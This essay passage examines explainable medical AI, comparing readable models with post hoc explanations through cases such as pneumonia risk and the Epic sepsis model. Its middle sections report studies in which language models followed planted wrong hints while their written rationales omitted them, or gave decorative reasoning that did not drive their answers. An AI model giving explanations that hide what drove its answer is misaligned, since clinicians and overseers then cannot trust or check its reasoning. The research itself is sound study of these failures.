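Caruana and colleagues also recount a case from the mid-1990s that is now a standard example in arguments for readable models. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

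Another program in the project learned if-then rules from the data, including a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the records because hospitals had usually sent people with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without that care.

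The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, a network could have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

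Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on data from the same project, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The asthma effect reappeared. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. A developer can repair such a model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

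The unrepaired model described the data correctly. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) pointed out that it would suit a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. It becomes dangerous only when someone uses it to decide on that care. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the danger, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care. Correcting the curve might even have made the model look slightly less accurate.

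The case shows that a readable model lets an expert find and remove a dangerous pattern, but the expert still has to recognise it. Asthma stood out because doctors know that it makes pneumonia more dangerous. A false pattern that matched what doctors expected would probably have stayed in the model. A SHAP chart might well have shown that asthma lowered the networks' predictions, so the case doesn't prove that post hoc methods would have missed the problem. But the researchers would still have had to retrain the networks to correct it.

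### Similar cases and named findings

The X-ray classifier could not recognise pneumonia with one curve per pixel, because a pixel's brightness means nothing without its neighbours. Researchers have instead tried to make part of a neural network readable.

A *prototype model* compares parts of the new image with parts of training images. Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced a well-known version in their 2019 paper *This Looks Like That*. A neural network turns each region of the X-ray into a list of numbers and measures how similar that list is to those of several stored examples, called prototypes. The final score is a weighted sum of these similarities. The doctor would see a box around the lower left lung, next to a patch from an earlier patient's X-ray that doctors had labelled as pneumonia. A prototype version of the sepsis score could show her the records of the most similar earlier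 patients.

The doctor can read the weighted sum and see that the network treats two patches as alike, but cannot see whether this is because of the cloudy tissue or because both images are slightly blurred. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that compressing an image, which people barely notice, could change what such a model treated as similar.

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts findings that have clinical names and then calculates the diagnosis from those findings alone. Suppose a network estimates a probability of 0.9 for consolidation and 0.8 for a blurred heart border, and a short formula follows:

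```
z = -2.5 + 4 × consolidation + 1.5 × blurred heart border
  = -2.5 + 3.6 + 1.2 = 2.3,   so the probability of pneumonia is 0.91
```

If a radiologist decides that the dense area is an old scar, she can set consolidation to 0, and the probability falls to 0.21. A heat map doesn't allow this kind of correction. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed these models in 2020 and tested them on knee X-rays. The models graded arthritis about as accurately as an ordinary network. But someone has to label the findings on the training images, and the model can't use any sign of disease that isn't on the list.

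The named findings may also carry information that their names don't suggest. If a developer trains both steps together, a consolidation value of 0.64 instead of 0.61 can encode something else that helps the prediction, such as which hospital took the X-ray. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues described this leakage in 2021. Training the steps separately reduces it but doesn't always remove it. Passing on only "yes" or "no" for each finding limits the hidden information but usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

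### Rudin's recommendation and the accuracy question

Rudin wants developers to use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that post hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful, and she calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. On well-prepared tables of meaningful measurements, she writes, neural networks and random forests often perform no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

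She adds that readability can improve accuracy, because developers who understand a model notice errors in its data. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. Changing the algorithm made a difference of at most 1%, and the team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and retraining the model.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require companies to report how accurate readable methods are at the same task. She concedes that readable models take more computing and expertise to build, that companies would find it hard to profit from a model anyone can copy, and that too broad a ban could drive companies away. The weaker rule seems more practical because it would let hospitals compare the two kinds of model without requiring a regulator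 to decide what counts as equal performance.

Caruana and colleagues' results support Rudin's claim about tables. They compared five kinds of model on the pneumonia data and on a much larger set of hospital readmissions, and obtained these AUCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
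| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

For pneumonia, the additive model with pairs was the most accurate. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it would assign the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time, compared with about 84% for logistic regression. For readmissions, it matched the boosted trees, a black box that combines many small decision trees, while logistic regression was clearly worse. The simplest readable model therefore isn't always accurate enough.

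A newer comparison, published in 2025 by Sven Kruschel and colleagues, also found no strict trade-off between a model's accuracy and its readability for data in tables. It covered seven kinds of additive model and seven common alternatives on 20 data sets. These were general benchmarks, so a hospital would still need to compare the models on data from its own patients.

Critics usually reply to Rudin that the most impressive medical AI works with images and text. She accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images and that readability is harder to define there, but argues that developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. The knee X-rays are an example. But prototype and concept models still use an opaque network to process the image, so they show only the last part of the calculation. Text is at least as difficult. A score that adds points for each word would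 treat "no sign of pneumonia" much like "sign of pneumonia", and the models that handle such differences well are usually large neural networks.

A hospital has good reason to ask for an additive model first for a sepsis score that uses laboratory values and vital signs. The case for requiring a fully readable model is much weaker for the X-ray classifier, because that requirement could mean missing more disease.

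### How a readable model becomes hard to read

A model in a readable form can still be too large to read. Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can keep about seven things in mind at once, and mentions decision trees with 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model has 56 terms. An expert can check them one by one in an afternoon, but a doctor in an emergency department would see only the few largest terms for her patient.

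The inputs may also not mean what their labels suggest. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which meant the rate was normal or nobody had measured it. Someone who didn't know this could badly misread the heart-rate curve. Overlapping inputs are a problem here too. If a sepsis model includes two blood-pressure readings that nearly always agree, training can divide the effect between their curves in many ways, and neither curve alone shows how much blood pressure matters.

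Even a simple model can be a black box if its formula is secret. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Judging from its documentation, people could follow the calculation if the company published it. If a hospital buys a point score with a secret formula, its clinicians can't follow the calculation any more than they could follow a neural network's.

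### How a language model comes to write a rationale

Suppose a doctor gives a language model the sepsis patient's notes and asks whether to start antibiotics. The model computes a probability for every possible next word, adds one to the text and repeats. It may first write that a lactate of 4.1 suggests poor blood flow to the tissues, then that the fast heart rate fits an infection, and finally that the doctor should start antibiotics. Researchers call the text before the final recommendation a *chain of thought*.

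Each new word depends on all the text before it, so a chain of thought can influence the answer that follows, but reasons written after the answer cannot. Chains of thought often improve accuracy, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) explains that they give the model more room for computation. But the network may already favour an answer before it writes anything, and the text may then only lead up to that answer.

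Doctors may not see the chain of thought itself, because many products hide it or show a summary, which a smaller model may have written. In other products, a language model describes a different model's output. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for kidney and pregnancy care in which a neural network predicts a patient's risk and a language model turns the main risk factors into a short clinical narrative. Errors can arise both when the system picks out the risk factors and when the language model describes them.

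In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a written rationale is faithful only if the answer depends on its steps and it leaves out no important cause, though it doesn't have to record every multiplication. Many developers seem to take faithfulness for granted. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought methods, and in 14 of the 35 medical papers, the central claims relied on treating the written reasoning as a view of how the model works.

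### Tests with planted cues

Researchers can test whether a rationale leaves something out by adding a cue to the question, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the rationale mentions the cue. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues did this with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 86 to 92% of the questions correctly without a cue.

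When the researchers added a hint that named a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option in 74 to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but still followed it in 80%. A doctor reading an explanation that left out the hint would have seen only medical reasons for the wrong answer.

Nobody writes "the correct answer is option B" in a patient's record, but records do contain errors. A mistaken diagnosis can pass from one progress note to the next until it looks like an established fact. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, came closer to this situation by comparing two kinds of cue on 8,627 medical questions. One was an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option. The other merely asserted that the wrong option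 was right. They measured how often each model chose that option and, for a subset of 1,153 questions, how often the visible answer failed to mention the cue:

| Model | Chose wrong option after invented claim | Chose wrong option after bare assertion | Answer omitted the claim | Answer omitted the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
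| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often, and the answers mentioned it less. Its source made a large difference. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often than normal when the assertion seemed to come from an authority, but only 4 points more often when it seemed to come from the patient.

The chains of thought omitted the cue much less often than the answers did, in only 2 to 19% of cases. So the chain of thought often mentioned a cue that was missing from the answer, which is the part users normally see. Companies that sell the most advanced models withhold the full chain of thought, so a hospital usually can't check it for what the answer leaves out.

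An explanation that omits a cue isn't always unfaithful, since the model may have ignored the cue. Among answers that didn't mention the invented claim, only 2 to 15% gave the wrong option, compared with 61 to 88% of those that didn't mention the bare assertion. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, although they consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

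Linzmayer and Elhadad then examined 40 chains of thought from the small DeepSeek model that had led to the wrong option without mentioning the cue. They cut each one off at various points, added the remaining text to the same question without the cue, and had the model finish it 30 times. The more of the text they kept, the more likely the wrong answer became. Its probability typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the text for cues with invented claims, and about 70% of the way through for bare assertions. The cue had evidently shaped the reasoning even though the text never mentioned it.

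### Removing evidence and damaging the rationale

Researchers can also remove a finding that the rationale cites and ask again. If the rationale cites the lactate as a reason to suspect sepsis, deleting the lactate should affect the answer. Afolabi and colleagues blacked out the cited passages one at a time, and the answer changed in only about 10% of cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a rate of 23.3% for six models on 150 exam questions.

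One of Bolla and colleagues' cases was a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect, whose mother had taken lithium. GPT-4o-mini recognised DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and listed the facial features and the heart defect among its reasons. It gave the same answer when they removed the facial features from the case, but a different one when they removed the heart defect. They conclude that the model cited the facial features as a reason but didn't use them.

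That conclusion is too strong. The test shows that the facial features weren't necessary for the answer, but they may still have contributed to it, as fever did in the three-finding sepsis score.

Bolla and colleagues also report that the cited findings mattered less when the answer was correct (21%) than when it was wrong (40%), which they take as a sign of shortcuts. But easy questions often contain plenty of overlapping evidence, and models answer difficult ones less consistently, so some of those answers may have changed by chance. The study is small, and some of its figures differ between tables.

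The most direct way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written rationale is to damage the rationale. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this with 14 language models, using questions from four medical benchmarks. After the models answered, the researchers deleted steps from the rationales, swapped important words or cut the text short, then let the models continue from the damaged version. Accuracy should have fallen if the answers depended on the rationales, but for 11 of the 14 models it changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. However, the models could still see the question and may have solved it again.

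Xu and colleagues also changed clinical details in the questions. In one question, they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness", but the rationale was still about the acute form and the recommended drug stayed the same. Across the 11 models whose rationales they had stored, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the rationale.

An unchanged answer was often reasonable. Two doctors reviewed 197 of the edited questions and agreed that the original answer was still defensible, or at least not clearly wrong, in 98.5% of them. The rationales are more worrying because they rarely reflected the new detail, so a doctor could not rely on them to check whether the model had taken a patient's unusual feature into account.

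The researchers call these rationales "decorative" because they don't drive the answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling them unfaithful, since a decorative rationale may still describe the relevant medicine correctly. A doctor can check its claims against the record and judge whether they support the recommendation, as she could with a textbook passage. Lack and colleagues, however, want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all, and would base trust on clinical studies of how well a system works.

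The results don't support one conclusion about all language models. Most of the models that Xu and colleagues tested were small, and the two trained specifically for reasoning differed: 80% of edits had no effect on one, compared with 51% on the other. Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment showed that a chain of thought can influence the answer. All four studies used exam questions, which a model may answer from memory, so the written steps might matter more in a long and confusing patient record. A manufacturer that presents written reasons as an explanation should therefore test them on its own model, with the kind of records its customers will use.

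### Reading the network itself

Some researchers look inside the network instead of relying on the text. They search for *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can name. Barez and colleagues describe an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers found that it combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The sum was correct, but the explanation left out part of the method the model had used.

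*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) describes an early medical application. Ahmed Abdulaal and colleagues separated an image network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active for any one chest X-ray, and used these features to generate radiology reports. In principle, a doctor could see which features were active for her patient and what each one stood for. But a language model named the features by summarising the reports of matching X-rays, so researchers have to test those names before a doctor can rely on them.

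## Why an explanation of the model is not yet a clinical reason

A doctor who knows exactly how a model reached its output still has to decide what to do for the patient. In the example of the three-finding sepsis score, the patient's predicted risk is 46%, and the screen lists lactate (18 points), low blood pressure (13) and fever (5) as the decisive parameters. "Lactate, 18 points" looks like a medical finding, but even if the list is completely faithful to the model, a doctor could interpret that entry in at least four ways.

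### Four claims about one input

| What the doctor might conclude | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The patient's lactate raised the score | Running the model with other lactate values |
| Raised lactate is more common in patients with sepsis | Comparing patients with and without sepsis |
| The lactate is part of what endangers this patient | Physiology, and studies that rule out other explanations |
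| Lowering the lactate would help this patient | Trials of a treatment that lowers it |

The list supports only the first claim, and only relative to the comparison group the developer chose. SHAP and LIME do not by themselves establish biological mechanisms or causes, as the review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* points out.

Researchers have compared patients with and without sepsis, so doctors know that raised lactate is more common in those who have it. An input's large contribution to a model's output is weaker evidence that the input is linked to the disease. The model may have learned a pattern that exists only in the hospital that supplied its training data, or it may use an input, such as the temperature of the blood sample, only to correct another input.

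Whether lactate endangers the patient is a causal question. In sepsis, a high lactate is largely a sign that something else is wrong, and some model inputs, such as the time a test was ordered, have no biological role. In 2018, Denis Agniel and colleagues examined laboratory tests in the records of two Boston hospitals and found that, for 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. A doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is probably worried about the patient. A faithful explanation of a model could therefore list "blood test at 3 a.m." as decisive, but cancelling the test would lower the risk score without making the patient any safer.

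*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026) describes a stricter standard from the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, who hold that a causal claim in medicine needs both a statistical link between cause and effect and a mechanism that connects them. A list of decisive parameters provides neither, because it only links an input to the model's output.

Even a real cause may not be worth treating, and only a trial can show whether it is. Paul Young and colleagues gave paracetamol or a placebo to 700 intensive-care patients with fever and suspected infection (2015). Paracetamol did not significantly increase the number of days patients spent alive and out of intensive care. In 1992, Peter Stacpoole and colleagues reported a trial in which the drug dichloroacetate slightly lowered lactate in patients with severe lactic acidosis but did not improve their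 survival. Both treatments would still lower the sepsis score, which would fall from 46% to 38% if the fever went away and to 11% if the lactate returned to normal, whether or not the patient was any better. The treatment most likely to save this patient is probably an antibiotic, which acts on an infection that is not among the model's inputs.

Mattioli and Pelillo suggest that feature attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, but that a doctor needs a counterfactual or mechanistic explanation to justify an intervention. This rule is useful if "counterfactual" means what would happen to the patient if something were changed, rather than how the model's output would change, which is what software-generated counterfactuals describe.

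### What the doctor can still learn from the list

Knowing which inputs raised the score is useful when the doctor has information that the model wasn't given. Suppose the patient had an epileptic seizure shortly before the blood test. A seizure can raise lactate without any infection, so the doctor has a reason to doubt the score. Without the list, she might not have realised how much the score depended on lactate. Hatherley and colleagues use the philosopher Maya Krishnan's term "reconciliation problem" for the situation where a doctor who can't see why a system gave its output has no rational way to resolve a disagreement with it.

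The list doesn't show how far the doctor should lower her estimate. If she subtracts lactate's 18 points, she gets 28%. If she runs the model again with a normal lactate, she gets 11%, because lactate also strengthens the effect of low blood pressure. Neither number accounts for the possibility that the patient has had a seizure and also has sepsis, so the doctor has to judge that herself.

A doctor's reasons for treating or not treating a patient come from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London quotes the computer scientist William Swartout, who defined a justification as showing why a system's actions are reasonable "in terms of principles of the domain". To justify a treatment, a doctor needs to understand the causes and effects involved in the disease and the principles that should guide her actions. "Lactate added 18 points" explains a sepsis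 score's output, but it doesn't justify giving antibiotics. She can justify them by saying that the patient has low blood pressure and probably an infection, and that waiting would be dangerous. These reasons would hold even if the hospital had no sepsis score.

### The case against post hoc explanations

Several critics argue that post hoc explanations fail even to describe the model. Rudin objects that a heat map shows which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on the same photograph of a dog. She adds that researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides this problem.

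*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) applies the objection to medical images. A highlighted area on a chest X-ray may contain cloudy lung tissue, part of the heart's outline and a texture produced by the X-ray machine. The doctor has to guess which of these affected the model's output, and she will tend to assume it was the one she would have used.

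The objection is right about what heat maps leave out, but the location they highlight still has some value. If a map highlights a hospital's metal marker, that is a good reason to distrust the output, whereas highlighting over the lung is a much weaker reason to trust it.

Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and so make it unnecessary. This is true of a simple formula meant to reproduce the black box's output for every patient, which will either fail for some patients or be good enough to replace the black box. But many explanations have a narrower purpose. "With a normal lactate, this patient's risk would have been 11%" is exactly true of the sepsis model, yet it could not replace the model. Rudin's argument therefore shows that an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, not that it must contain something false.

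Rudin also argues that if an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, users can't trust the explanation or the model, because they can't tell which 10% the explanation gets wrong. By that standard, doctors would have to give up many laboratory tests. They can use an imperfect test because researchers have measured its error rate and a second test can often confirm the result. Explanations on a hospital screen rarely come with a measured error rate or a way to confirm them.

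More seriously, Rudin argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs but use different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the COMPAS scores that US courts use, found that race helped to predict the scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which correlate with it. Similarly, an explanation of a sepsis score could name fever when the network had used the white-cell count. Rudin proposes calling such explanations "summaries of predictions". The change would be easy and might discourage doctors from reading them as the model's reasons.

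Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, are more concerned with the effect on doctors. They say a post hoc explanation comes from a second algorithm, fitted to the first one's outputs. It gives doctors "ersatz understanding", meaning they feel they understand the black box better but know no more about its inner workings. People also tend to turn fragments of information into a convincing story, and a simple explanation can make them overconfident.

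This is a fair description of LIME, but not of every method. Grad-CAM uses the network's own internal values and passed the tests with scrambled networks. According to Hatherley and colleagues, critics hold that any match between a post hoc explanation and the model's reasoning is due to chance. That can't be right for a method that passes such a test. The claim about false confidence needs experimental evidence. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no content produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones.

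Babic and colleagues also ask that similar patients receive similar explanations. If changing a few pixels leads to a very different heat map, a doctor will reasonably question the device. They conclude that regulators should not make explanations a condition for selling a medical device, which could be good advice even if explanations sometimes help. They accept that researchers can use explanations to generate hypotheses, and they would let doctors request new outputs for changed inputs to learn how a model behaves without examining its internal workings.

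They make an exception for decisions about scarce resources. If a hospital used predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets a dialysis machine, they would prefer a readable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients have a claim to know the rules in advance. A post hoc explanation would not meet this claim, since it only approximates the rule the hospital applied.

Ghassemi and colleagues call explanations a "false hope" only for decisions about individual patients. Explanations can still help developers and auditors, who can look for patterns across many cases. But a doctor sees one explanation for one patient, and if it looks strange, she can't tell whether the model or the explanation method has failed. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather hospitals relied on thorough validation, which means testing the model on patients whose outcomes are already known. Their argument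 is convincing for heat maps, which a doctor has no way to check, but weaker for counterfactuals, which are easy to verify.

### The case for approximate explanations

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's calculation, since scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes a similar argument about the ideal gas law, which describes no real gas exactly but still explains how gases behave. But physicists know at which pressures and temperatures the law breaks down, while a doctor reading a SHAP list has no such guide to where it misleads.

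Hatherley and colleagues claim, among other benefits, that explanations help users predict how a model will respond to changed inputs, which gives them some causal understanding of the system. They cite a 2021 experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations improved such predictions. The participants were crowd workers judging criminal reoffending and types of forest, not doctors judging patients. The result is compatible with the theorem that SHAP shares can't reliably show what happens when an input changes. The theorem rules out a guarantee for flexible models in general, but people may still learn from examples how a particular model behaves.

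Hatherley and colleagues also point to an experiment in which radiologists made more accurate decisions with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. If this holds up in practice, hospitals have a reason to show heat maps even if no one can say why they help. People make the same argument for accepting black boxes without explanations.

They concede that an explanation can't show that an output is correct, but think it can help a doctor justify her decision. They would combine it with what Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning call institutional explanations, which cover who built the system, why they designed it as they did and what they did to avoid bias. The doctor would also have information about the system's reliability and the unusual cases in which it fails. Most of the justification then comes from this other information rather than the heat map. The explanation of a single output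 adds most when it reveals a conflict with something the doctor knows, as with the patient who had a seizure.

### How far the comparison with human experts goes

Hatherley and colleagues argue that critics hold software to a higher standard than people. Experts also reconstruct their reasons afterwards, and doctors rely on them anyway. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* (Fenech and Buston, 2020) likewise calls the human brain a black box. In a 1977 demonstration, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

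A stated reason can also be good even if it was not the real one. Hatherley and colleagues imagine a manager who rejects new equipment, citing a lack of money. The lack of money is real and justifies the decision, but the manager actually fears that the equipment would change their own role. They would refuse even if money became available, so the stated reason is a poor guide to what they will do next. The same could happen with the sepsis score. If the screen lists lactate but the network mainly used something else, a doctor may wait for a second lactate result and then find that a normal value hardly changes the score.

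So it would be unreasonable to reject an explanation merely because it doesn't reproduce every step. But a model differs from a human colleague when the doctor wants to ask a question. Fenech and Buston point out that people can probe a human decision in conversation. If a colleague is worried about the lactate, the doctor can tell her about the seizure and she can change her mind, even if the hospital's software has no field for seizures. She can also say what finding would convince her that she was wrong, and she is responsible for her advice.

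A locked sepsis model is easier to question than a colleague in one respect, because it can recompute the risk for 20 different lactate values, whereas a colleague might get annoyed or defend their earlier answer. But the model responds only to changes in its own inputs. A doctor can type the seizure into a language model, though the reasons it then gives may leave out what actually changed its answer.

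Doctors also have reasons to trust a colleague that don't depend on her explanations. She has passed examinations, and others have seen her work for years. By the same standard, software would need a comparable record of performance, and some philosophers think such a record is all a doctor needs to trust it.

### Whether proof of benefit is enough

London argues that medicine has always used treatments without knowing why they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. He thinks opaque models are not radically different from these treatments, and that choosing a less accurate model to get an explanation can lead to deaths.

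He adds that plausible explanations have misled doctors before. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed taking out more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that this was false. Blackman and Veerapen quote another example, from McCoy and colleagues. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them, but the drugs increased deaths. A list of decisive parameters headed by "irregular heartbeats" could have encouraged the same mistake.

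Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argue in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021) that a doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from checks of the software, tests of how it behaves when conditions change, its past record and expert judgment. They think that explaining a black box with a second algorithm doesn't solve the problem, because doctors then need a reason to trust the second algorithm.

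This is close to the view of the German students who were happy to rely on a well-tested system. Durán and Jongsma, though, distinguish believing an output from acting on it. A reliable score can justify believing that a patient's risk is 46%, but the decision to start a treatment with serious side effects still depends on professional judgment and what the patient wants.

The comparison with drugs has weaknesses. Blackman and Veerapen quote the reply that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient led her to do so, even if she doesn't know how lithium works. With a black box, she doesn't know which facts led to the recommendation. London's examples therefore show that doctors can act without understanding how a treatment works. This is different from acting without knowing the grounds for a judgment.

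Trial results may also be harder to transfer between hospitals for a model than for a drug. The body works in much the same way in any hospital, but a model's input data depend on the staff and equipment. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the model could not grade.

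A model can become less useful in a new hospital even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a sepsis alert detects 80% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it produces 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so two in three alerts are correct. In a ward where only 50 of 1,000 have it, it produces 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so fewer than one in three is correct.

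Blackman and Veerapen answer that explanations would not solve this problem, since a model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong output. They recommend that doctors compare their patients with the patients in the training data. This would catch some mismatches, such as when a model was trained only on adults, but it would not have revealed the poor lighting. Hospitals can find that kind of problem only by testing the model on their own data.

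A more practical difficulty with relying on proof of benefit is that it hardly exists yet. Lunde found outcome studies for only three authorised AI devices. Most of the evidence concerns accuracy, and an accurate alert does not help if doctors ignore it or would have treated the patient anyway.

### The test of the Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure that researchers found by testing involves a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records. Hundreds of those hospitals had adopted the model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

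| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| AUC in the Michigan test | 0.63 |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Stays with sepsis but no alert | 1,709 (67% of those with sepsis) |
| Stays with sepsis that had an alert but no timely antibiotics | 183 (7% of those with sepsis) |

About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. In most of those cases, doctors had given antibiotics in time, so the alerts could have made a difference in only 183 stays. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it, but a different alert threshold would not have changed the AUC.

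Explanations of individual scores would probably not have exposed this. The model issued no alert in the 1,709 cases it missed, so a doctor would have had no reason to open an explanation. When it did issue an alert, an explanation listing a fast pulse and a high temperature would have looked reasonable. Wong and colleagues found the problem by counting how often the model was right.

However, more openness might have helped people find a cause. The model was a form of logistic regression, which a doctor could in principle have read, but Epic kept the formula secret. The news site STAT reported in 2021 that one of the inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Such an order predicts sepsis well in old records because doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, but it is of little use in a warning because the doctor who placed it already suspects one. Anyone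 who saw it on a list of the model's most influential inputs could have spotted the flaw.

The case shows that a manufacturer's own figures are not enough to establish reliability, and that a hospital has to repeat the test with its own patients. This doesn't refute London or Durán and Jongsma, who ask for good evidence of reliability.

### An unsettled dispute

Blackman and Veerapen searched six databases in May 2024 for arguments about whether medical AI must be explainable. They found 34 publications from six years and 25 journals, with no consensus and no trend toward either side. One camp follows London in putting reliability first, while the other follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wants to make explainability a fifth principle of medical ethics for AI, alongside autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm.

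They conclude that none of the arguments makes explanations necessary as long as a clinician makes the decision. But they think the arguments from fairness and fundamental rights rule out black boxes that decide on their own, and they accuse many defenders of explainability of treating every black box as if it decided on its own.

Babic and colleagues argue that because explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, the best explainable one can be at most as accurate as the best one overall. This is true of the algorithms that could exist, but developers have to choose among those they manage to build, and the most accurate of these may well be a readable model, as in Rudin's work on the electrical grid. The argument also doesn't apply to post hoc explanations, which leave the model unchanged. These could reduce accuracy only if a regulator banned models that are hard to explain,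 as Babic and colleagues fear.

Some authors in the review argue that patients can't give informed consent to a treatment if no one can explain the AI that recommended it. Blackman and Veerapen reply that consent has never required an understanding of mechanisms. Doctors often diagnose "idiopathic" diseases, whose cause is unknown, and make other diagnoses by ruling out the alternatives. By one estimate Blackman and Veerapen cite, up to two-thirds of patients receive no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom.

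These comparisons cover only part of the problem. A doctor who diagnoses an idiopathic disease can say which findings led her to the diagnosis, even though she can't say what caused the disease, and after a diagnosis by exclusion she can list what she ruled out. A black-box recommendation comes without such grounds. Still, before agreeing to antibiotics, a patient mostly needs to know the likely benefits, the risks and the alternatives, and a doctor can explain these without explaining the sepsis score.

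Blackman and Veerapen also argue that a doctor who has other information about the patient can decide without an explanation, while a doctor who has none can't judge whether the explanation is any good, so it doesn't help her. But doctors usually know something about the patient, though not enough to decide. The doctor who knows about the seizure can't diagnose sepsis from that fact alone, but knowing it makes the list useful to her.

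Defenders of explainability worry that a doctor who can't see a system's reasons won't be able to defend herself in court, whether she followed its advice or rejected it. She might then follow every recommendation to be safe. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* also warns that fear of liability shapes how doctors behave, and says they should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output.

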